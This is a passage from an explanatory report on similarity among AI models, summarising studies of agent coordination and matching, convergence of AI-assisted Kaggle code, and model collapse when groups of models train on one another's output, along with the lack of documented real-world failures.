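| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The figures are the share of pairs that gave the same answer. Models were much better than people at matching, which helps when two agents need to agree on a meeting place or a file format. They were worse than people at giving different answers. Their written reasoning often included the correct strategy of picking something obscure, but two copies still match if they arrive at the same obscure city.

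Mixing different models cut unwanted matches here from 27% to 8%, though people still did better. The rate for copies also varied widely between models. Gemma 3 gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time when it was supposed to differ, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 11% of the time. Without Gemma, the average for copies is about 23%.

The models could produce many other valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had 14 of them list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, matches fell to 12% between copies of the same model and 3% between different models. Using this simple procedure with a mix of models therefore brought matches down to the human level. Raising the temperature also reduced matches, but not to the human level, and it made the models worse at matching when they were supposed to.

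The questions were simple, some categories had thousands of possible answers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A trading firm's agents would have different instructions and private data, which should make them less alike. Still, the experiment suggests that telling an agent to be different works less well than giving it a reason or a method to be different.

### Code written with AI help

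People who use similar models may still produce different work, because they can reject or change what a model suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined real use by analysing 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to make the best predictions from data.

Many such programs contain a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a reference to a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 91.9% in May 2026. It would have reached about 55% if the earlier trend had continued.

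To see whether the programs had also become more alike in general, Burtch used two measures. Counts of words and short phrases captured how people wrote the code, and an embedding made for code captured what it was meant to do. In a test with artificial programs, the embedding grouped programs that used the same method under different variable names, while the counts grouped programs that used the same names.

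By mid-2026, the average distance in wording between programs in the same contest was roughly 9% smaller than the pre-ChatGPT trend predicted. Burtch found no significant change in approach. Variable names and routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts converged most, while the choice of machine-learning method did not. Burtch attributes this to programmers specifying the method they want and leaving the details to the assistant.

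The result for approach is less certain than the contrast with wording suggests. The estimates are compatible with a fall of up to about 16% in the distance between approaches, which would be larger than the change in wording. Contests with more signs of AI use also had somewhat more similar approaches, though this link was about half as strong as the link for wording. But a second measure, based on how many distinct directions the programs in a contest covered, showed no narrowing of approach.

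Kaggle also rewards people for beating one another, which gives them a reason to try something different. An office worker who just wants a bug fixed may accept the first method an assistant offers. The study didn't identify which company's assistant each person used, so it can't show whether a mix of assistants keeps code more varied. But people were free to choose among rival assistants, and their code still became more alike in wording.

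### Models that learn from one another's output

Language models increasingly train on web pages that other language models wrote. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output tends to lose rare facts and phrasings and to accumulate errors, which researchers call model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) reports a training experiment that tested whether several different models would degrade less than one.

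Researchers divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. All the copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies as training data for the next round. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the copies predicted real Wikipedia text.

A single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the data rather than a share of it, but it soon deteriorated. Averaged over the ten rounds, a group of four did best. With models about three times as large, a group of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but the groups still did better in the long run.

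Mixing models from different companies helped too. When Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-2 were trained on each other's output, they consistently predicted real text better than two copies of either one. But adding more models trained on the same text didn't prevent collapse. Today's competing models train on many of the same web pages, so having many of them may protect against collapse less than it seems to.

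A mix slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the range of what the models could predict well narrowed over the rounds in groups of every size. These models have a few hundred million weights at most, and companies that train frontier models filter their data and keep adding human text. The experiment is good evidence that diversity *can* slow collapse, but it does not measure how fast knowledge is narrowing outside the laboratory, if it is narrowing at all.

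### The search for a real failure

None of these studies documents a real-world failure traced to similarity between different companies' models. This is only weak evidence that no such failure has happened. Standard measures of herding exist, but the survey of trading agents found no study that applied them to agents in live markets, and none that recorded coordination between firms in those markets.

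The closest examples of system-wide effects had causes other than similarity between language models. Ross and colleagues mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, but this happened long before anyone traded with language models. Burtch mentions failures at Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike, each of which disrupted many organisations that depended on the same supplier. Kyle Behm's repeated job rejections came from a single hiring algorithm that many employers used.

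To determine whether a failure happened because different developers' models are alike, investigators would need to know which model and version each firm used and what information the model received. They could then give the same information to other models and see whether those make the same mistake. Few firms publish such records, and developers withdraw old models, so the models may no longer be available for testing if an investigation starts a year late.
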